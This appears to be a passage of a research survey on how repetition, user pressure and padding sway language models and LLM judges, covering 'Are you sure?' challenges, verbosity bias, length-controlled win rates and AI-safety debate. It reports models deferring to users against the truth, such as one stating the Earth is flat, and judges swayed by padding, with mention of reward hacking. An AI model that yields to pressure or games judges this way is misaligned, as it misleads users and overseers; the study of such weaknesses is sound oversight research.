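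The first challenge also made the model's confidence less trustworthy. The researchers measured this with the *expected calibration error*. They sorted answers into ten bins by the probability the model gave them and calculated

error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. GPT-3.5's error rose from 0.17 before the challenge to 0.30 after it. Since the model was consistently overconfident, its average confidence should be roughly its accuracy plus this error, or 87% before and 75% after. So its confidence dropped, but only about half as far as its accuracy.

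Being asked "Are you sure?" is some evidence of a mistake if people question wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose they do so twice as often. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has odds of 7 to 3, and the question halves them to 7 to 6, or 54%. A sound model should therefore become less confident but keep its answer, especially since the remaining 46% is spread over several other options. In the experiment, the challenge followed every answer automatically, so it carried no information, although the model had no way to detect this.

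Rewording the challenge prevented the drop in accuracy. When Krishna and colleagues repeated the original question instead of asking "Are you sure?", accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% over the rounds. When they also asked the model to gather relevant facts, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.7%. So having to answer again does not always make the model less accurate. Repeating the whole question puts more repeated text into the context than "Are you sure?" does, yet it improved accuracy, much as giving models the whole prompt twice did in experiments by Leviathan and colleagues.

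The researchers attribute the harm from "Are you sure?" to deference, citing the model's apologies. Every reply to that question began with an apology, such as "I apologize for the error", even when there was no error. Apologies fell to 44% of replies when the original question was repeated unchanged, and to zero with the request for facts. Those two versions improved accuracy by the same amount, so apologising can't be what does the harm in every case. The implied criticism in "Are you sure?" seems a better explanation than the apology. The model's earlier answers also remain visible throughout, which can itself affect a model's replies.

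### Telling repetition from deference

The experiments so far differ in which of the two they contain:

| Test | False claim repeated | Partner pushes for a change |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe" four times | Yes | Yes |
| Logical, credibility and emotional appeals | Yes | Yes |
| "Are you sure?" | No | Yes |
| Original question asked again | No | Hardly |
| Duplicate tables from one source | Yes | No |

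In the Schuster and colleagues experiment (last row), a second copy of a table moved models by about 30 percentage points even though no user favoured either date. This shows that repetition can affect models without deference to a user. The "Are you sure?" result shows that models can also defer when no claim is repeated. The tests in the first two rows combine repetition with deference, yet people tend to cite them as evidence that repetition persuades language models.

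A model can defer to a user without being given much of an argument. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2, a fairly recent reasoning model, at first resisted the claim that the Earth is flat. After the user turned the dispute into a matter of personal trust, the model wrote "Just you and me" and then stated that the Earth is flat. This is one conversation, and the model may have been playing along, but it seems unlikely that the model changed its answer because it had read the claim too often.

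Another test by Huang and colleagues, meant as a defence, also helps distinguish conviction from deference. They selected questions on which each model had given in before, and added an instruction to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". GPT-4o-mini then kept 95.0% of its correct answers, up from 60.1%, and Mistral-7B kept 72.1%, up from 35.7%. If the user's messages had convinced these models, the added instruction shouldn't have helped so much, so deference is the more natural explanation. Qwen2.5-7B barely improved, from 39.2% to 41.8%, so it may have been convinced, or it may be bad at following the instruction.

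These experiments can't show that the instruction is a good remedy, because the user is always wrong and a model that never changes its mind would get a perfect score. The same problem applies to the fine-tuning that the researchers tried next, which raised GPT-4o-mini to 98.6% and left Llama-3.3-70B almost unchanged at 13.7%. A judge that can't be persuaded by a good argument is no use in a debate, so any such test also needs cases in which the model starts out wrong and the user is right.

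A cleaner experiment would separately vary the source of a claim and how often it is stated. The claim would appear once or four times, either in the user's messages or in a document the user has no stake in. If repetition raised flip rates from 10% to 14% with the document and from 30% to 50% with the user, repetition without pressure would account for 4 points of the user's 20-point increase. The other 16 would come from insistence, which a judge reading a transcript might never face.

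An even sharper test would set deference against repetition. The user could mention four times that other people make a certain claim, and say each time that they are wrong. Deference should then push the model away from the claim, and repetition should push it towards the claim. Researchers could also give the finished conversation to a fresh copy of the model, as a transcript of two strangers talking, and ask it the question. That copy would have nobody to please, and its position would be close to that of a debate judge. None of the conversation experiments here ran either test.

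Until someone does, high flip rates in conversation are compatible with GPT-5-nano's null result on truth ratings. No user argued for the claim in the rating test, so the model had little reason to defer. Random changes also affect the two measures differently. Random rises and falls in ratings cancel out in an average, but a conversation test that starts from correct answers and stops at the first wrong one counts any slip as a flip. A model that slipped at random on 5% of checks would show no average change in its ratings, but would flip on 19% of questions within four turns.

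## Padded and repetitive answers scored by language model judges

When a language model judge compares two answers, nobody is pressing it to agree, so its verdict is less likely to reflect deference than a reply in a conversation is. Experimenters can add redundant text to one answer and see whether the verdict changes. Most such experiments study *verbosity bias*, a judge's preference for longer answers that are no better, and only some of the added text repeats a claim.

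### The repetitive list test

The most direct early test is the "repetitive list" attack from 2023. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%).

One question was about the central dogma of molecular biology. The original answer listed two processes, transcription and translation. The padded answer put "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased" before these, with the same definitions in other words. Claude-v1 judged the padded answer more in-depth, while GPT-4 detected the redundancy and chose the original. GPT-3.5 judged the padded answer "more detailed and accurate", although both answers made exactly the same claims. This hints that restating something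 can make it seem more correct to a judge, not just more thorough, but the evidence is one sentence from an obsolete model.

The judges' instructions already included a warning not to let length influence them, but this evidently didn't help Claude-v1 or GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was tested on only 23 answers, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. The word "rephrased" in the example also makes the padding easy to spot, so GPT-4 might have failed more often with subtler rewording.

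Position may also have contributed to the failures. The padded answer comes first in the published example. In a separate test with pairs of similar answers, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases and GPT-3.5 did so in 50%. All the judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so position alone didn't sway them, but it could have determined their choice once the answers differed slightly.

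### Why a preference for longer answers proves little

In the first experiment of *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had a small model write 100 answers to each of three writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. Longer answers are often better because they can cover more of the question, so GPT-4 may have preferred them for their quality rather than their length.

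Saito and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's choices with those of people, using an existing set of conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful of two. People tended to choose the longer one too. GPT-4 mostly agreed with them when they did, but often disagreed when they chose the shorter one. The researchers turned this difference into a measure:

verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer answer)

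If a judge disagrees with people 45% of the time when they choose the shorter answer and 12% of the time when they choose the longer one, its bias is 0.45 − 0.12 = 0.33. A negative value means the judge favours shorter answers. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

This measure is better than counting how often a judge picks the longer answer, but a positive score doesn't show that the judge favors longer answers more than people do. Suppose people and a judge each choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, but agree only as often as chance would predict. The judge will disagree with 60% of people's choices of a shorter answer and 40% of their choices of a longer one. Its score is therefore 0.20, even though it chooses longer answers as often as people do. GPT-4 may have scored lower than GPT-3.5 partly because it agreed with people more often overall.

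The measure also treats people's choices as correct, so a judge that perfectly copied a human weakness for long answers would score zero for bias. Saito and colleagues accept this assumption because they were studying judges as cheap replacements for human raters. It is less acceptable in scalable oversight, where the supervisor may be rewarding answers that only look good.

The measure also does not account for the size of the length difference between the two answers. The direction of the bias can depend on the task. Saito and colleagues cite an experiment on news summaries in which GPT-4 gave shorter summaries higher scores for faithfulness and coverage. The effect was strong only when GPT-4 scored one summary at a time.

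### Padding against real content

Another approach is to control what the extra words contain. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 *expansion pairs*, each with a short answer and a version that a model had elaborated without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should declare a tie. The paper also used 25 *truncation pairs*, each with a thorough answer of about 485 words and a copy cut to about 40% of that length. Here the longer answer is more complete, so a good judge should choose it.

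The bias score for expansion pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A score of +0.40 could mean that the judge chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs and the shorter one in 30%, or that it chose the longer one in 40% and declared a tie in the rest. Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025, first with a minimal prompt and then with an instruction to analyse the answers step by step:

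| Judge | Expansion bias, minimal prompt | Expansion bias, step by step | Complete answer chosen in truncation pairs, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

With the minimal prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favoured padding, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't. Claude's score of −0.12 could easily be chance, because with 50 pairs the standard error of a score this close to zero can be as high as 0.14. It is too weak to support Soumik's description of Claude as preferring concise answers. Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are large enough to be convincing.

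A judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on the truncation pairs, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score doesn't show that it can distinguish content from padding. Expansion doesn't sway GPT-4o or Claude, but their high scores on the truncation pairs show that they aren't indifferent to length in general.

In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the data, a vote for the longer answer is a vote for the original. In a separate test, four of the five judges also strongly preferred headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. If the expanded answers had more formatting, some of the apparent verbosity bias would be a preference for formatting.

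*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges that handle images as well as text. Making the same answer wordier swayed them even more than changing the order of the answers.

### Whether reasoning protects against padding

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from an adaptation of the CALM benchmark. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM to test judges for 12 biases. To test for verbosity bias, a language model is told to lengthen one answer in each of 500 pairs by adding redundant text but no new information. The judge compares the two answers before and after this change, and its robustness is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

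*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can answer directly or "think" first by writing out its reasoning. Another model made the worse answer in each pair wordier. Thinking first raised Qwen's average consistency across two groups of tasks from 73.86% to 83.48%. Consistency rose from 59.5% to 71.9% on difficult chat questions and from 88.3% to 95.1% on reasoning tasks.

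Part of this gain came from thinking making the judge steadier in general. In another condition, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, for example about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. Qwen's consistency on the difficult chat questions was then 84.1% without thinking and 89.1% with it. Padding lowered consistency by about 25 points more than the irrelevant sentence without thinking, and by 17 points more with it. On this rough comparison, about 7 of the 12 points that thinking gained on those questions came from protection against padding, and the other 5 from general steadiness. On the reasoning tasks, padding did hardly any more damage than the irrelevant sentence, with or without thinking.

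In Soumik's results, by contrast, asking for a step-by-step analysis moved four of the five judges further towards the longer answer and left the fifth unchanged. GPT-4o went from near neutral to +0.26. Having to analyse two equally good answers may lead a judge to choose between them on weak grounds. This would fit Claude Sonnet 4's results on a separate set of 400 comparisons, where its share of ties fell from 24% to 4% when it analysed the answers first. But GPT-4o's share rose from 4% to 11% on the same set, so this can't be the full explanation.

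The two studies also define success differently. Jayarao and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was better, and reasoning can help a judge find the mistake in the worse one. The expansion pairs contain no mistake. Reasoning may therefore protect a judge when there is something to check, but have little effect or even do harm when there isn't. Judges that learned to reason in training may also do better than judges instructed to analyse step by step.

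Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested more judges, again on pairs with a better and a worse answer. They had a model lengthen the worse answer and shorten the better one, then counted

sensitivity = correct verdicts that became wrong / verdicts that were correct before the change

If a judge was right on 200 pairs before the rewriting and wrong on 50 of them afterward, its sensitivity is 25%. Sensitivity to length was 66.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41.2% for Qwen3-8B, 30.5% for o4-mini, 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.0% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

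Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps against bias. That may be true across their 12 biases, but the results for length are mixed. They count o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as reasoning models, but not Kimi-K2-Instruct, which did much better than o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Length was also clearly o4-mini's worst bias. The best *reward models*, which return a single score for an answer and often supply the reward in training, had sensitivities of 12.5% and 15.5%, although they write no reasoning.

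These figures probably don't measure padding alone, because shortening the better answer can remove something useful. Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping only the rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human preference, which left 291 of 500 pairs for length. Either rewriting often changed which answer was better, or Gemini was swayed by length, as its +0.40 in Soumik's test suggests. If Gemini was swayed, the filter removed some of the pairs on which padding sways judges most, and the sensitivities are too low.

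### The newest judges punish padding

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran the CALM test on current models, with an important addition. The original test pads only the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes padding looks perfectly robust. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer. The table gives the change in the share of verdicts for the padded answer, in percentage points:

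| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chooses an answer more often when it is padded, whether it is the better or the worse of the pair, and the five judges from 2026 choose it less often. These five already chose the better answer in 94 to 98% of the original pairs, so padding the worse answer could make them choose it only slightly less often. The small changes in the middle column therefore don't mean that they ignore padding on worse answers.

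One question asks for the price of a pen, given the prices of a book and a magazine. The padded version of the better answer describes the same subtraction twice and adds phrases such as "interestingly enough" and "quite simply". It ends, "Thus, it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1." The padding makes the conclusion sound more confident but doesn't repeat it more often, since the original and padded versions both give the price twice.

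Lukassen and colleagues count this reaction as a bias because they told the judges to ignore length and the padding adds no errors. But it may be good judgement. Both answers in each pair were written to be correct, and the better one was meant to be only clearer and more coherent. Padding makes an answer less clear, so if it makes the better answer harder to read than the worse one, a judge that switches is applying the right standard. Without human verdicts on the same pairs, it is hard to say how many of the switches were mistakes.

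Reasoning doesn't seem to explain why the 2026 judges penalized padding. All five did so, but only GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned before answering, at a low setting. The other three had reasoning switched off, though all five wrote a short explanation before the verdict. Thinking helped protect Qwen3-4B against padding, but that protection may matter less for current judges, which no longer reward this sort of padding.

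Only three of the eight typed decision models in the same study (Jev, Kev and D1) penalised padding on the better answer by more than the study's threshold. Another of the eight, Clef Flash, leaned towards padded answers. Padding raised an answer's share of verdicts by 6 points when it was the worse answer and by 5 points when it was the better one.

### Length-controlled win rates

Developers often compare models by their *win rate*, the share of questions on which a judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. If the judge favors long answers, a model can raise its win rate by writing more. In 2024, Dubois, Galambosi, Liang and Hashimoto proposed a correction for AlpacaEval, a widely used win-rate benchmark. The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been the same length.

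The method starts from the judge's ordinary verdicts and fits a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes with two possible values:

log-odds of a win = a + b × tanh(d / s) + c × h

Here *a* is the overall difference in quality between the two models, *d* is the length difference for a question, and *s* is the standard deviation of those length differences. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of an extremely long answer. The last term allows for the difficulty of the question, *h*, which may affect one model more than the other. The regression finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best predict the verdicts.

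The next step is to set only the length term to zero. The formula then gives a new probability of winning for each question, and the average of these probabilities is the *length-controlled win rate*. Suppose that on one question quality and difficulty contribute 0.4 to the log-odds and length contributes 0.6. The total of 1.0 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 60%.

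This regression can't correct for repetition when answers are the same length. Suppose one 200-word answer gives four reasons, and another gives two reasons and then rewords both. The length term is already zero, so the correction doesn't change it. If the judge mistakes the reworded reasons for new ones, the regression will attribute the advantage to quality. A model that learned to fill a fixed number of words with restatements would keep its whole gain in score. Word limits in debates also don't correct for repetition within the limit.

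The correction can also be unfair to a padded answer. The regression estimates one average effect of length for content and filler alike. If longer answers usually win because they contain more content, *b* will be positive. A judge like GPT-6.1 Sol may already have marked a padded answer down, and the correction then lowers its score again to remove a length advantage it never had.

The regression could include a term for repetition, such as the share of sentences that restate an earlier one, but someone would first have to measure that share reliably. A measure as noisy as the automatic similarity scores in Lai's debates would leave most of the effect of repetition uncorrected.

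### Which tests repeat a claim

The tests in this area all go by the name of verbosity or length, but they add different things:

| Test | What differs between the answers | Whether claims recur |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | One answer has a reworded copy of its own list | Yes, every item in the list |
| CALM padding, as used by Lukassen and colleagues | One answer has extra redundant phrases and sentences | Partly |
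| Soumik, expansion pairs | One answer elaborates without new facts | Mainly adds words |
| Soumik, truncation pairs | One answer has more content | No |
| Saito and colleagues | The answers differ naturally in length | No |
| Jayarao and colleagues | The worse answer is wordier | Mainly adds words |
| Zhou and colleagues | The worse answer is longer and the better one shorter | Mainly adds words |

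Only the repetitive list test, the smallest and oldest of the tests, restates whole claims throughout. None of the tests compares restated claims with other filler of the same length, so the newest judges could be penalizing padded answers for repetition, empty phrases or length in general.

These tests also don't show whether repetition makes a judge believe a claim. In the CALM test, both answers are supposed to be correct (the pen costs $1 in either one), so repeating part of one can't persuade the judge of anything false. A judge that marks the padded answer down is assessing how well it is written, and might still believe a false claim after reading it four times.

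A better test would use pairs in which one answer rests on a false claim. One version of that answer would restate the claim three times, and another would contain neutral filler of the same length. The judge would score accuracy and writing quality separately, because repetition could raise one score while lowering the other. If the version with the restated claim scored higher on accuracy than the version with filler, that would show that repetition made the judge more likely to accept the claim as true, even if the writing score fell.

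## Debates judged by language models

In most of the padding tests, restating part of an answer couldn't persuade the judge of anything false. A debate is different because one side is wrong, and each debater has several turns to repeat its case.

### Where claims come back

Repetition arises in debates such as the three-round ones that Khan and colleagues ran in 2024. One question was what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. Debater A argued, correctly, that he was looking for a source of protein, while Debater B argued that he was scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists.

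| Round | Debaters' instructions | What recurs in the Tangier debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening | Give the judge context and argue for the answer | Each debater states its answer at least twice |
| 2. Critique | Attack the flaws in the opponent's argument | Both reuse their answer and their quotation, and mention the opponent's claim in order to dismiss it |
| 3. Defence | Answer the opponent's criticism | Both use the same answer and quotation for a third time |

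Debater B used the same 46-word quotation three times, and the copies take up about half of everything B wrote. The quotation tool marked each copy as genuine, but it only confirms that the words are in the story, and the passage doesn't name the speaker. Repeating the quotation therefore adds no evidence that Paul said it. In the story's next line, Paul frowns and objects that such tourism could spoil a lot of good meat, which suggests that he is the one looking for protein. Neither debater quoted that line, and the human judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

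Khan and colleagues told the debaters not to write summaries, so these debates have no closing statements. They also told the debaters that repeating a quotation brings no advantage and that the judge deducts points for repeated arguments. The prompt for the language model judges contains instructions to weigh each side's strengths and weaknesses and to distrust unverified quotations, but no rule about repetition.

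The method for choosing arguments could have encouraged repetition, despite the instructions to the debaters. For each turn, the strongest debaters wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a copy of GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, picked the most persuasive. If repetition sways that model, it would favour candidates that repeat earlier claims.

The eight-turn debates that Lai studied do include closing turns. Later turns resembled earlier arguments more closely, partly because they had more earlier arguments to match. A separate model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, tended to give somewhat lower quality scores to debates with more of this overlap. It scored each debate as a whole and didn't pick a winner, so its scores don't show whether repetition helped or hurt the side that used it.

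### What accuracy can hide

Khan and colleagues used difficult reading questions, each with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo as judge chose the right answer 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy, and 48% with no help, about the same as guessing. When it could read the story, it reached 92.5%. Debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between no help and reading the text. These models are long out of date, but later studies still build on the design.

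High accuracy doesn't rule out a repetition effect, because both debaters repeat themselves. Suppose the evidence in a debate favours the right answer by 3 to 1, and repeating a claim doubles its odds. If both sides repeat themselves equally, the effects cancel and the odds stay at 3 to 1. If only the wrong side repeats itself, the odds fall to 3 to 2, and the judge's confidence in the right answer drops from 75% to 60%.

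Even equal repetition may not cancel completely, since repetition narrowed the gap between Gemma's truth ratings of likely and unlikely claims.

Accuracy in consultancy can hide a repetition effect in another way. It is an average over the runs for the right answer and the runs for the wrong one:

accuracy = ½ × [P(judge accepts the right answer) + 1 − P(judge accepts the wrong answer)]

Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If it accepts 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, its accuracy is 60%. If repetition raises those rates to 80% and 60%, its accuracy is still 60%, even though it accepts more answers of both kinds. Detecting this change requires separate results for consultants arguing for right answers and those arguing for wrong ones.

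### Longer arguments

Khan and colleagues report that their judges favoured longer arguments, even when these were worse. They ran a tournament between versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, with each model given target lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words per argument. The debaters' Elo ratings, a measure of strength borrowed from chess, rose with argument length.

Longer arguments won more often in the tournament, but this doesn't show that they were worse, since a longer argument has room for more evidence. The finding that they were worse seems to rest on the researchers' own reading of the debates. For example, they noticed that revising an argument in response to criticism often made it much longer, and they couldn't tell whether it then won because it was better or because it was longer.

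Debaters were asked for 100 words per argument, and arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150 were rejected. Consultants could write up to 300 words per turn, so debate and consultancy had the same total limit of 900 words. One debater could still write twice as much as the other, but GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to 100 words.

In another test, the debaters could present quotations but no arguments of their own. GPT-4-Turbo judged these debates more accurately than the usual ones. Leaving out the arguments removes most of the restated claims, so a repetition effect could partly explain the higher accuracy. But it also removes misleading interpretations of the quotations, which seems a more likely explanation.

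### More rounds

Adding rounds gives debaters more chances to repeat themselves, but also to say something new. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed high but didn't improve, while GPT-3.5's fell significantly after the second round. The researchers suggest that the debater arguing for the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on.

Susceptibility to repetition fits GPT-3.5's results better than GPT-4-Turbo's. When GPT-4-Turbo rated candidate arguments, it gave those for the wrong answer lower probabilities in later rounds. GPT-3.5 may have been swayed by repetition, but it may also have lost track of a long transcript.

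The consultancy results are more informative, because no opponent's repetition can cancel the consultant's. GPT-4-Turbo accepted both right and wrong consultants less often as the rounds went on, and its accuracy rose. If repetition were a strong influence, the extra rounds should have made both more convincing. This is the best evidence in these experiments against a large repetition effect, but it isn't conclusive, because a model acting as the judge questioned the consultant between turns. Khan and colleagues think the questions made the judge less deferential, which could have outweighed an effect of repetition.

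Kenton and colleagues tested weaker judges on more kinds of task, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and consultant. Cutting the number of rounds from three to one had no significant effect on accuracy in debate or consultancy. In consultancy, judges could still have grown more trusting over the rounds, if their trust rose whether the consultant was right or wrong. The test could also have missed small changes in accuracy, because with 128 questions per task, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

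The weakest judge, Gemma-7B, did no better with debate than when answering directly, even when the debaters had a text it couldn't see. Debate did help GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro when the debaters had such a text. Without one, it helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. A judge that can't follow the arguments might be the most likely to rely on how often a claim appears, but none of these comparisons tests that.

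Speaking last didn't give a debater a significant advantage either. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debates in which both sides wrote at the same time and debates in which one side always replied to the other.

### The critic's first message

The clearest evidence on later turns comes from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One copy of a strong model answered a programming or logic problem, and another copy acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. In the consultancy version, the first copy defended its answer without a critic.

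The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. For each label, this combines *P*, the share of the judge's uses of that label that are right, with *R*, the share of answers deserving that label that the judge finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so a judge that accepts every answer does badly. The researchers also read the judges' explanations and recorded how often a correct verdict involved real checking, such as tracing the code on a new input:

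| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, full debate | Judge checks, critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
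| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, removing every turn after the critic's first message barely changed the scores. The full paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), attributes the whole gain over consultancy to that first message. The judges gave the same verdict with and without the later turns in 94 to 99% of cases. This agreement is stronger evidence than similar scores alone, which could hide many verdicts flipping in opposite directions.

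A single message can be enough, because once a judge has confirmed an objection for itself, rereading the objection gives it no reason to change its confidence. In one of the programming problems, the task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposed program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and noted that a tree with three nodes can't have a total of 3, because the smallest total is 5. The judge worked through this example and rejected the program.

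The extra repetition in later turns therefore made little practical difference to these judges' verdicts. But both sides spoke in those turns, so any effects of repetition could have cancelled out. The comparison also uses verdicts rather than probabilities, so it would miss shifts in confidence too small to change a verdict.

The agreement figure also covers only the pairs whose judges usually checked the critic's claims. The judges in the last two rows often summarised the debate instead. In one case, a critic correctly noted that a program failed when *n* was 0, but gpt-oss-20B rejected the objection by citing a special case that the code didn't contain. Judges that don't check claims may be more easily swayed by repetition. However, the judges in those two rows both checked about twice as often when they read the full debate as when they read only the critic's opening, but their scores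 didn't rise noticeably.

Elasky and colleagues also note that one-sided speeches can make a judge more likely to agree with the proposed answer. These speeches repeat the answer unopposed, but they also give reasons to believe it, so repetition may not be the cause.

Later turns may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a judge's verdicts as rewards. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the first speaker reply to its critic raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. The reply lets the speaker both rebut the critic and repeat its own case, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

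### Judges that discuss a case

Language models can also debate as judges, by discussing which of two answers is better. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had one model score two answers and a second model criticise its verdict over three rounds. The first model could revise its verdict after each criticism. The researchers tested nine pairings of models for four biases:

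- position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears
- verbosity bias
- bandwagon bias, a tendency to follow a claimed majority
- chain-of-thought bias, which they define as a change of verdict when the judge first reasons about the question independently

Each bias was measured as in the CALM test, by how often the verdict stayed the same after a change such as padding one answer. Lower consistency indicates more bias. After the first round of discussion, consistency fell by an average of 8.4 percentage points for verbosity, 9.4 for position, 11.1 for chain-of-thought and 4.4 for bandwagon. None of these averages changed by more than a percentage point over the next two rounds.

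Bias may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which could make verdicts less stable even when no answer is padded. Running the discussion twice on the same unpadded answers would show how much of the drop comes from instability. Consistency also counts every changed verdict equally, so it doesn't show whether the judges moved towards the padded answer or away from it.

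Padding didn't change more verdicts in the second and third rounds, even though the models kept discussing the same two answers. This is weak evidence against an effect that builds with each repetition, because the models may have reached agreement by then, as Ma and colleagues suggest. Discussion seems to matter more than the number of models. When another model read several judges' separate verdicts and made the final decision, average consistency was only 1.4 points lower than with a single judge.

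### Repetition at a fixed length

No published experiment seems to have varied only repetition, with length held fixed, in a debate judged by a language model. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) comes close by having a judge compare a neutral correct answer with an emotive wrong one, at limits from 30 to 300 words. But the limit changes for both answers at once, and neither has to repeat anything.

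The closest match involves persuasion rather than judging. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had one model try to talk another out of its answer. When the persuader was a reasoning model, the researchers sent its reply with its written-out thinking, without it, or with a substitute in its place. The repeated conclusion and both kinds of filler were as long as the original thinking:

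| Sent with the reply | Share of cases in which persuasion succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding raised the success rate by 16 percentage points, and repeating the conclusion at the same length raised it by another 8.6. Length alone could therefore explain about two thirds of the gain from the repeated conclusion. The repeated conclusion also did better than the persuader's actual reasoning. Content still mattered, since adding another model's reasoning made persuasion less successful than adding nothing.

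This is fairly direct evidence that repetition can persuade a language model beyond the effect of length. A debate judge may respond less strongly, because the model in this experiment saw only one side, as in consultancy, and may have been deferring to the persuader. The conclusion was also repeated to fill the whole space of a reasoning model's thinking, probably many more times than a debater would repeat it.

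Copying could also explain part of the effect. The models answered by choosing a lettered option, and the conclusion presumably named one. Zhao and colleagues found that the models being persuaded paid most attention to the conclusion and to confident phrases, and that hiding the words that received the most attention sharply reduced persuasion. These results are consistent with copying, but they would also occur if the models understood the conclusion and found it convincing.

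## Debates judged by people

People aren't obviously safer judges of debates than language models are. Repetition raises the truth ratings that people give to isolated statements, but in a debate an opponent can object. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four rhetorical techniques sway people who judge debates. Repetition wasn't one of the four, although one technique was similar.

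### Four planted biases

The researchers built debates from four short detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, for example, the culprit is a guest whose high heels mark the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Both debaters first presented facts, then made their accusations, then replied to each other. The judges read the debate but not the story.

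A language model wrote a plain debate for each story, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a particular bias. The researchers did this for both sides and all four biases, in two versions each, which gave 64 rewritten debates in addition to the four plain ones. The rewritten side was right half the time. After exclusions, 369 people recruited online each judged one debate; 297 judged a rewritten one and 72 a plain one. They earned a small bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit.

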